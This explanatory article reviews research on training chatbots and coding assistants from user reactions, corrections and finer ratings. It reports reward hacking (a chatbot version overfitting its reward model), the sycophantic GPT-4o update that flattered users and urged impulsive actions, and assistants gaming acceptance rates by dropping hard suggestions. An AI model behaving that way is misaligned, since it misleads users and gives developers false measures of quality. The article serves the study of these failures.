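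Nie and colleagues call the next problem ending bias. Users often give a thumbs-up as they leave, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. A reward model can't easily separate ratings for the help from ratings for the pleasantries, so it learns to reward flattery.

The balance of positive and negative ratings also differs between uses. Suppose 90 percent of ratings are positive in romantic role-play and 60 percent in image generation, with equally many ratings in each. A model that recognized only the type of conversation and ignored the response would rank a random thumbs-up message above a random thumbs-down message 70 percent of the time, counting ties as half. That score could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to judge quality. Part of P[Love]'s 85 percent may also come from recognizing the type of conversation.

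Finally, a user's earlier mood affects the rating. Someone who was delighted two turns ago may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply, and the reward model can predict that rating from the earlier messages without measuring the reply's quality.

Mood and type of conversation are especially unhelpful in reinforcement learning. When a chatbot writes several responses to one prompt, the earlier conversation is the same for all of them, so these clues can't affect which response scores highest. That depends on whatever else the reward model has learned, such as a tendency to score farewells highly. Nie and colleagues based their four reasons on a small study and did not publish measurements of each bias, but the farewells in Han and colleagues' live test are independent evidence for ending bias.

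### A smaller role for reactions

Nie and colleagues kept the thumbs-up and continuation models for the more limited job of helping to rank responses. For each prompt taken from user conversations, a model writes several responses. The main reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, scores them, and the thumbs-up and continuation models' predictions are used as additional scores. If the best response is good enough, it goes into the training set for the next version. A response with an unnecessary farewell could still gain a little from its predicted thumbs-up, but it would also be judged on the annotators' criteria. The chatbot isn't trained over thousands of rounds in which it could learn to produce what the thumbs model overrates.

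The failure of version 12 contributed to this caution. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred version 12's responses to those of the previous version 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual win rate of 50 to 65 percent. A reward model trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7 percent of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell 2.9 percent. The chatbot had learned to score well with one reward model without becoming more engaging. Later versions kept their win rates below 65 percent, and engagement rose again.

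Version 12 overfitted to a model of annotators' preferences, not to thumbs, so carefully collected labels don't prevent reward hacking. Reactions make reward hacking easier because they are noisier and the company has less control over what they reflect.

A chatbot can also develop undesirable habits that the reward does not encourage. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A developer who saw this increase might wrongly attribute it to users' ratings.

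The live tests in this project measured engagement, which is no better a measure of correctness than heart reactions are. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. But version 7, the last one before the launch, scored 50.5 percent on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68 percent for the standard Llama model of the same size. That loss may be acceptable for a product built around conversation with fictional characters.

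### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious version of the problem. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

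Among other changes, the update altered how the model used its memory of past conversations, added more recent data, and added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs reward probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

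Changes to training that are harmless separately can cause trouble in combination, so testing each one alone can miss the problem. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the thumbs reward has a share w of the total weight, training favors flattery when 3w is greater than 1 − w, or when w is above 25 percent. Developers could therefore raise w from 10 to 20 percent and training would still favor the frank answer. Now suppose another change makes flattery more personal and increases its lead in the thumbs reward from 3 points to 5. With w at 10 percent, the frank answer still wins by 0.9 to 0.5, but with w at 20 percent, the flattering answer wins by 1.0 to 0.8.

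OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model in a live test seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to go with the users' response and released the update.

The live test could not have been a fully independent check. OpenAI's live tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and training had just rewarded the model for better thumbs ratings. If flattery produced some of those ratings, it would have improved the test results too.

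By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and overlooked how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when live tests look good.

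This account is OpenAI's own early assessment and contains no measurements, so it doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. It does show that OpenAI released a model that had received favorable user ratings in training and testing, then withdrew it within days.

OpenAI still describes thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-down is therefore a good reason to examine a conversation. The cause may be a false statement, a justified refusal or an unwelcome truth, and someone has to read the answer to find out which. The absence of a thumbs-down is much less informative, because a user who enjoys being told that a bad plan is brilliant has no reason to complain.

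### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Anthropic has compared users' ratings of its chatbot, Claude, with a separate assessment of the conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory about being under surveillance, declare a partner toxic, or write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged.

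An AI classifier searched for these patterns in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Of all the ratings, 79.8 percent were thumbs-up. The table compares this baseline with the rates for conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm and for those in which the harm appeared to have happened.

| Area affected | Harm was possible | Harm appeared to have happened |
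|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Users rated all three kinds of risky conversation more favorably than average, and did so consistently across subjects. A chatbot trained on these ratings could learn to confirm users' suspicions and make their decisions for them.

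Users can give a thumbs-down for a mistake only after they recognize it. People who adopted a false belief mostly continued to hold it and rated the conversation well, while people who sent a message written by Claude sometimes regretted it at once and could say so. However, the low ratings for harmful actions are partly a result of the method, because the classifier often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret.

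The ratings also improved while the conversations became riskier. The share of thumbs-up rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later, and the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over roughly the same period. A developer tracking only the thumbs would have seen the improvement but not the increase in risk. The risky conversations did not necessarily cause the higher ratings, since Claude became more capable during that year and, as Sharma and colleagues note, the people giving feedback may have changed too.

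Anthropic also cautions that people who leave ratings may not be typical users and are more likely to rate conversations that went especially well or badly. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300.

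It is debatable whether the high ratings are a mistake. In one example the researchers invented, a tired user who hasn't eaten all day asks the chatbot to decide what they should do next. One response firmly tells them to stop and eat. The other gives the same advice but asks what sounds more doable. The researchers' grader counted the firm response as disempowering, though many people would find it more helpful. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others, in which case the ratings would accurately measure what people want.

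The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the highest-scoring responses made such answers neither much more nor much less common. This reward model did not show the users' apparent preference for risky conversations, but it would not correct that preference either.

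### Learning from accepted edits

Coding assistants get more specific feedback. When an assistant suggests a change to a program, the developer can accept it, dismiss it, or ignore it and keep typing. An acceptance refers to one change on a particular line, so it avoids much of the credit assignment problem created by a heart at the end of a long conversation. If the developer dismisses the suggestion and types something else, the new text may also show what the assistant should have suggested.

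*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a single Microsoft model that completes the line a developer is typing, corrects nearby lines and suggests related changes elsewhere. During reinforcement learning, another language model provides the reward by labelling each suggestion good or bad. Microsoft uses developers' acceptances and dismissals mainly to compare versions of the model in live tests.

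In the latest test, the new model and an adjusted editor together reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10.06 percent, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Developers also kept slightly less accepted code, though that change could easily be due to chance.

Dismissals depend on more than the quality of the suggestions. In another test, Microsoft kept the same model but stopped the editor from repeating suggestions that developers had ignored. Dismissals fell by 22.4 percent, more than twice the reduction in the test of the new model. If Microsoft had treated every dismissal as evidence of a bad edit, it would have been training the model to fix a problem in the editor. The Copilot team also notes that a correct edit can be unwelcome when it appears, and that it is sometimes better to suggest nothing.

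Training directly on acceptances would also create opportunities for reward hacking. Suppose an assistant makes 50 easy suggestions, of which developers accept 80 percent, and 50 difficult ones, of which they accept 30 percent. Altogether they accept 55 suggestions and dismiss 45. If the assistant stops making difficult suggestions, its acceptance rate rises from 55 to 80 percent and dismissals fall from 45 to 10. But developers lose 15 suggestions that they would have accepted, and these may have saved them the most work. Rewarding the number of accepted characters instead would encourage long suggestions, including ones that developers accept and then mostly delete. Counting only the characters that remain some time later, as the Copilot team does in its live tests, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a bug can survive in a program unnoticed for years.

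An alternative is to reward the assistant for predicting a known edit. *NES* (2025) gives a suggestion 1 point if it matches a reference edit exactly, up to half a point if it is similar, and −1 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on whether a developer was busy, impatient or easily persuaded. But it penalizes a different edit that would have worked equally well and that a developer might have accepted.

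## Corrections users write in conversation

Chatbot users often explain what was wrong with a response in their next message, whereas a thumbs-down includes no reason. For example, a user might reply to a summary of a news story that the politician never said the second quotation. That reply identifies the faulty passage and the error in it. To use these corrections, developers have to find them in ordinary conversation, decide which apply to other users, and convert them into training data.

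### Finding the feedback

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* uses the same five categories as Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Both use a language model to read the whole conversation and label the user's follow-up messages.

| Category | Example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The user asks again in other words | A hint that the answer missed the point |
| Error with correction | "The vote was on Tuesday, not Thursday" | Problem and fix |
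| Error without correction | "That date is wrong" | Problem, or only a verdict |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | Doubt, or a gap in the answer |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | Verdict |

Complaints are much more common than praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5 percent of the messages, the user tried again and gave feedback, for instance by adding a detail or criticizing the answer. Only 1.3 percent were praise. After the fifth turn, 83 percent of messages were retries of this kind, since satisfied users have usually left by then.

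Feedback can be hard to distinguish from a new request. "Can you add a chart?" could mean that the answer should have had one, or that the user has just thought of it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, two researchers labeled the same conversations, and their agreement on the exact category had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini chose the right category 49 percent of the time and found only 36 percent of the feedback. Newer models probably do better, but the messages are still ambiguous.

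Praise is also a risky signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were trying to get the chatbot to break its rules, and praised it when it did. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would therefore reinforce some answers that break its rules. Refusals explain few of the complaints, because they made up less than 3 percent of responses whether users complained or not.

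The next step is to remove messages that only express personal taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues keep a message if it identifies a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or missing information that matters to anyone asking the question, and drop requests such as "make it shorter". Jin and colleagues found that 36 percent of 5,000 WildChat users preferred concise answers and 50 percent preferred expansive ones, so shortening everyone's answers because some users asked for it would displease more people than it pleased.

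### Does the feedback lead to better answers?

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether the content of a complaint helps a strong model write a better answer. They took exchanges in which users had complained about a weaker chatbot's answer. GPT-4o-mini then answered each original request twice, once with the chatbot's answer and the complaint, and once with only the request. A reward model compared the two new answers.

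On conversations from LMSYS, a site where people test chatbots against each other, the version that used the complaint won only 48 percent of the time even when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19 percent when the model was given only the original request.

The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on answers of both kinds. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly simple two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat conversations.

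| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training data, the one that used the complaints gave the best results on the easier test and the worst on the harder one, where Vicuna did worse than with no training. One explanation is that the rewritten answers contain things that users asked for only later. Suppose someone asks for a summary and then says it should be in French. A French summary is the right reply to the second message, but training a model to give it in reply to the first teaches the model to guess. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that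 guessing hurts on WildBench because its requests already state clearly what the user wants.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the automatic judges instead. In their experiment with deliberately inserted errors, a large model fixed more errors with feedback than without it. Yet an AI judge preferred the revision made without feedback in 38 percent of cases and the one made with feedback in 27 percent, and called the rest ties. In the 205 cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose that revision just 55 percent of the time.

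The judge could recognize these errors when two answers were otherwise identical, choosing the original over the copy with the inserted error at least 96 percent of the time. But two separate revisions also differ in wording, layout and length, and the judge seems to have given these differences too much weight. Revisions made without feedback tended to polish the style, while feedback led to more changes in content.

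This is a good reason to doubt the 48 and 19 percent win rates, which came from an automatic judge, but a weaker reason to doubt the training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training and tested whether a model can repair an answer when given feedback on it. The models that Liu, Zhang and Choi trained had to answer new questions without any feedback. A complaint can be very useful for repairing the answer it refers to and still be a poor training example for the original request.

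### What a verdict, a problem and a fix are worth

In the same experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much detail the feedback gave. Gemini 3 Flash took 500 answers from OpenAI's o3 model and made four faulty copies of each by reversing a cause and its effect, deleting an essential detail, swapping one name or number for another, or reversing a logical condition. For each copy, it wrote three short messages in the style of a hurried user. One explained the fix ("You put < instead of >"), one pointed to the problem ("Check your if statement"), and one said only that the answer was wrong.

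Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised the copies, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked the results.

| What the message said | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The small model gained more percentage points, but it also had more errors left to fix. Explaining the fix cut the errors missed by the large model by 68 percent and those missed by the small model by 62 percent. A complaint alone cut them by 25 and 20 percent, respectively.

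The models differed more in how much they depended on being given the fix. Naming the problem gave the large model 70 percent of the benefit of a full explanation, compared with 53 percent for the small model. A capable model can often work out the fix when told what is wrong. If this holds for real users, people who can spot an error but don't know the right answer could still give a strong model most of the benefit of a full explanation.

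The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. The two less detailed messages were tested on only 400 faulty answers, compared with 2,000 for the full explanation. In a separate breakdown for the large model, the success rate was 81.7 percent with no message, 84.9 percent with a bare complaint and 90.9 percent with the problem named. The order is the same, but the 3-point gain from a bare complaint could be due to chance. For answers with cause and effect reversed, the bare complaint lowered the success rate from 84.8 to 79.6 percent, perhaps because the model changed something that had been right.

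The simulated messages were also more accurate than real ones. The model that wrote them had inserted the error itself, so every complaint was justified and referred to the right mistake. Real users also complain about correct answers and may blame the wrong part of a faulty one.

The scoring also favored detailed feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each revision against the message that explained the fix, so a model that had received this message had already been given the standard for its score. This matters less when the error is real and has one obvious fix. But the human annotators who checked the scoring could not rule out that some revisions had introduced new errors.

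On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the success rate from 70 to 89 percent for the large model and from 26 to 53 percent for the small one. Success meant doing what the complaint asked for, which a model that never saw the complaint could only guess. Human annotators also often disagreed with the judge about whether a revision had succeeded (kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors). The results for real conversations therefore support the claim that models can follow feedback, but are weak evidence that the answers became more correct.

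### Training on rewritten answers

Jin and colleagues turn users' complaints into pairs of answers for training. When a user's message contains feedback, Llama-3.1-8B rewrites its previous answer to address it. DPO, a method that trains directly on comparisons, then teaches the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. Each pair comes with a short description of the user's preferences, which a language model writes from the user's past conversations. With this description, the model can learn that one user likes statistics without giving them to everyone.

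The researchers compared this with training on answers the model rewrote from scratch, without seeing the feedback. The table's first column shows how often an AI judge, imitating the user, preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original one. The other columns show scores on two standard tests of following instructions.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
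| None | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Answers rewritten from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers rewritten using feedback | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on the feedback. The feedback's content added about 6 points in the test based on individual users, but only about 1 point or less on the standard tests. This suggests that complaints in ordinary conversation are more informative about what a particular user wants than about how to improve answers for everyone. Ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the original Llama's 73 percent of the time, but they did not compare the two kinds of rewriting.

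Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, then removed pairs of low overall quality. Without these filters, the gain in the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. However, if automatic judges miss real corrections, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, such filters will also discard some of the most useful rewrites. User variety also helped, as training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten.

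In a separate test on mathematics, simulated users pointed to the faulty step in each of 10,000 wrong solutions without correcting it, with messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. The messages were more reliable than most complaints because they came from a dataset in which people had marked every step as right or wrong. The published comparison is only with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing which step was faulty.

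### Learning from the next message word by word

A rewrite still leaves the model to work out which differences between two long answers matter. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by using the user's next message to assign credit to each token (a word or part of a word) in the original answer:

1. The model gives an answer y to a conversation x, and the user replies with a message o.
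2. The same model reads x again, this time with o added as a hint about what the user will say next. It doesn't write a new answer, but calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the old one.
3. For each token y_i, the method compares the two probabilities:

   A_i = log P(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log P(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

4. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and tokens with a negative A_i less likely when the model sees x without the hint.

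In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes-or-no answer. The model replies "YES", followed by a comma and a clause repeating the claim, and the user objects that they wanted only one word. Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers that of the comma from 0.60 to 0.06. If each score is the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, "YES" gets about +0.1 and the comma gets −2.3. The model learns to stop after "YES", whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the correct word too.

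The method needs neither a reward model nor a classifier to find the feedback. If the user changes the subject, the hint hardly affects the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. When a user who had asked for an email followed up with a multiplication problem, the scores were close to zero throughout.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones.

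| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains from selected conversations are small but appear on every test. Older ChatGPT models had written the answers in these conversations, so Qwen was learning from complaints about another model's mistakes. Training it to imitate those answers would have made it worse. In a check with the smaller Qwen3-4B, imitation cut the AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, while the new method raised it to 46.1 but lowered mathematics and code scores by about a point. A run with the follow-up messages shuffled between conversations would show how much of the improvement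 depends on what users wrote.

The method adapted to individual tastes much faster. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, the trained model beat the original in over 85 percent of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method has no way to distinguish helpful corrections from attempts to make the model unsafe, so users who encourage rule-breaking could gradually train it to comply.

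### Asking the model for an answer that would earn praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, treat feedback as part of the prompt. They train a model to take a question and a comment, such as "correct but wordy", and produce the answer that received that comment, so the model learns from bad answers as well as good ones. After training, a user can put a favorable comment before a new question to request a good answer.

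In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer o to a question x, under a comment c, with probability

P(o | x, c) ∝ P_original(o | x) × P(c | x, o).

Suppose the original model writes a good answer 20 percent of the time and a bad one otherwise, and that good answers earn praise with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.1. Then 18 percent of all answers are good and praised, and 8 percent are bad and praised, so asking the model for an answer that would earn praise raises the share of good answers to 0.18/0.26, or 69 percent. In a second stage, the model is asked for answers that would earn praise, receives new comments on them, and trains on the comments it actually received. Answers that were meant to earn praise but drew criticism therefore become examples of the faults that the criticism describes.

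On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.0 percent before training, 28.8 percent after the first stage and 38.7 percent after the second. A standard method that used numerical scores from the same AI reviewer reached 38.4 percent. The model had learned what the comments meant, since on one test it got 68.5 percent right when the prompt contained praise and 17.1 percent when it contained harsh criticism.

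Text alone thus worked about as well as scores. It may not have worked better partly because most comments were general verdicts, such as that the reasoning was clear, and few identified a particular mistake. Comments in the style of ordinary users still helped, though less than those in the style of a professional reviewer (32.8 versus 35.3 percent in a smaller training setup).

GPT-5-nano wrote all the comments. For the first stage, Luo and colleagues chose one right and one wrong answer to each question, so they had to know the correct answers. Real conversations don't provide this even mix of right and wrong answers. Praise for brevity also made answers shorter and shorter and training unstable, until the researchers removed comments about length.

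### When politeness looks like approval

These methods assume that the model interprets the user's reaction correctly. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store and trained each night on the attempts its user seemed to approve of. A separate model judged approval from the user's request, words and next action, without seeing whether the purchase was right. The shopping model initially scored 13 out of 100 on a fixed set of test tasks, and reached about 62 within a week when trained on attempts that had actually succeeded.

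The shopping model did badly when simulated users reacted as people often do, with vague replies and polite exits. After it failed to buy a pair of loafers, one user replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judging model gave this reaction the top score. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three such failures on the first night and mostly learned to stop buying anything. Its score fell to 3 or less and never recovered.

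A few misreadings do so much damage because a model fails often early in training. Suppose the model succeeds at 15 tasks out of 100, and the judge correctly detects approval after 60 percent of successes but wrongly detects it after 5 percent of failures. The judge will accept 9 successes and about 4 failures, so nearly a third of the training examples will be wrong. If it misreads only 1 percent of failures, that share falls to about 9 percent.

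Kongsilp therefore built a judge that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result and ignores it if not. On recorded reactions, this reduced the share of polite complaints and give-ups misclassified as success from 15.8 to 1.0 percent, but the new judge also recognized only 59 percent of plain acceptances, down from 70 percent. Four of five shopping models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, while the fifth collapsed after training on a single misclassified reaction. By day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their training examples were failures. They had received only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for models that learned from the true outcomes, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the decline.

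Larger models also have trouble reading tone. The 32-billion-parameter model that labeled the judge's training data misclassified about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, although it had generated them. All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the improved judge's instructions included an example almost identical to the failed loafers purchase, so real reactions may be harder to read.

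However well a system interprets a user's messages, it can't learn from them what the user doesn't know. In a customer-service test, simulated customers asked an assistant to change bookings or orders but could not see the database where it made the changes. They often thanked it sincerely for work it had not done, and 80 percent of the conversations that the improved judge accepted were failures. After 30 days of learning from the accepted conversations, a 1.7-billion-parameter assistant's success rate had fallen from 23 to 4 percent. Learning only from true successes also lowered the rate, to 13 percent, apparently because most of those successes were airline tasks and the assistant got worse at the others. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 percent was not statistically significant.

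## When finer ratings repay their cost

Chatbot users decide for themselves how much to explain, but developers who pay annotators can choose how much detail to ask for. Developers can add steps to the scale, ask about smaller units, or ask for separate ratings of different kinds of error. On a fixed budget, collecting more detail about each response usually means rating fewer responses.

### More steps on the scale

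Annotators usually compare two responses, partly because people use numerical scales inconsistently, as Gajos noted. A comparison can still have several levels. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators rated the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta then treated the top two levels as the same in training and discarded the others, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*.

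They propose turning every level into a label Z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. The reward model then minimizes the average of

−Z log P − (1 − Z) log(1 − P),

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first response is better. If Z can only be 0 or 1, this is the usual training method.

The theory assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. The table shows the least noisy labels that satisfy this assumption on each scale when that share is 80 percent.

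| Levels | Labels | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (80% of the time), 0 (20%) | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1 (20%), 0.75 (80%) | 0.01 |

All three sets of labels average 0.8, so with unlimited data they would produce the same reward model. With limited data, the finer labels contain less noise for the model to fit by mistake. Liu and colleagues prove that labels on a finer scale never have a higher Rademacher complexity than two-level labels. This quantity measures how easily a model can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a better guarantee of accuracy on new data.

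The researchers tested the theory on two small language models. They simulated the labels with a larger reward model and treated its predicted preference as the true share. The table shows accuracy on a separate benchmark, averaged over five runs. "Ideal" means the label was the exact share.

| Levels | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
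| 3 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Ideal | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Five levels came close to the ideal, but an option for ties accounted for most of the gain. On new pairs from the training dataset, accuracy was 93 to 94 percent with every scale.

A tie option would probably help less with real annotators. In the simulation, one in five two-level labels favored a response that only 20 percent of people preferred, but no three-level label did. Real people report their own preferences, so some may still choose the less popular response. If 70 percent chose the first response, 20 percent called it a tie and 10 percent chose the second, the average would still be 0.8, but the variance would be 0.11, so the tie option would remove about a third of the variance instead of almost two-thirds.

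Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer that response. Annotators must then estimate public opinion, and if they use the label when only 60 percent would agree, the reward model will learn exaggerated preferences. Very fine scales may not help either, since Kluver and colleagues found that ten-step ratings contained no more information than six-step ones.

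Keeping the ties requires no extra work from annotators, because they have already read both responses. With the total fixed at 32,768 comparisons, making a quarter of them ties raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Training on ties alone failed, since a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

### Combining ratings from several people

Extra rating levels help little if the method for combining ratings does not use them. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025), 39 crowd workers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on a scale from −5 to 5. The study compared two methods of using some workers' answers to predict how a separate group of 19 had answered. One method averaged the answers and adjusted the result toward the usual distribution. The other was a neural network trained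 on other questions.

Averaging predicts how many people will answer −1 or lower by counting how many of the sampled workers did so, which treats a −1 and a −5 alike. The network can use the difference. For example, if a usually positive worker answers −5, the others may be unusually negative too.

| Steps on the scale | Workers the network needed to match an average of 18 |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 17 |
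| 5 | About 10 |
| 11 | About 8 |

When Kagrecha and colleagues used error measures closer to those for reward models, the saving on a five-step scale fell from 44 to 29 percent. Training the network also takes ratings. In their example, averaging 20 ratings for each of 10,000 items takes 200,000 ratings. The network needs 14 per item plus 20,000 for training, or 160,000 in total, which is 20 percent fewer. By the same figures, a project with fewer than about 3,300 items would need more ratings with the network than without it.

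The same people answered every question, so the network could learn each person's habits, which is harder when each user rates only a few answers. Kagrecha and colleagues also created the coarser scales by grouping the 11-step answers, and they did not train a reward model on the results.

### Marking errors within a response

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) first tested the effect of rating smaller units by training GPT-2 to write less toxic text. An automatic toxicity detector either scored the finished text or scored the text so far after each sentence. In the second case, each sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the score.

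If a text's toxicity score is 0.1 after one sentence, 0.7 after two and 0.6 after three, the sentences get rewards of −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1. These add up to −0.6, the same penalty the finished text would get, but most of it now falls on the second sentence, which added most of the toxicity. GPT-2's measured toxicity was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per text, and 0.081 after training with one per sentence. The same detector supplied both kinds of reward, so the gain from rewarding each sentence came from better credit assignment.

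In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues also separated types of error. Crowd workers read a model's answers to factual questions, along with the Wikipedia passages the answers should have used. They marked irrelevant or repetitive text in the answers, marked false or unverifiable claims, and noted missing information. The researchers trained a reward model for each type of error. One scored each clause for relevance, another scored each sentence for accuracy, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness.

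The language model received a reward at the end of each segment:

reward = Σ_k w_k R_k − penalty,

where R_k is the score from reward model k, w_k is its weight, and the penalty discourages large departures from the original model. The relevance and accuracy scores were +1 for no error and −1 for an error, with weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Ignoring the penalty, a relevant and true one-clause sentence earns 0.8, while a relevant but false one earns −0.2.

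The table shows the percentage of segments in which the reward models detected no error, for this training and for ordinary training on overall preferences.

| | Before training | Overall preferences | Separate error types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses without irrelevance or repetition | 51.3% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Sentences without factual errors | 74.9% | 78.1% | 81.6% |

These percentages favor the fine-grained method because the same reward models were used to train it. But human evaluators also found fewer errors of both types in its answers. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5 percent of cases and less complete in 9.5 percent. On overall quality, they preferred its answers in 30.5 percent of cases and the other model's in 24.5 percent. With 200 test questions, that last difference could easily be due to chance.

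Separating error types also gave the developers more control. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers almost 50 percent longer and raised the share of sentences without factual errors from 76 to 86 percent. A single preference score contains one compromise between brevity and completeness, and developers would have to collect new ratings to change it.

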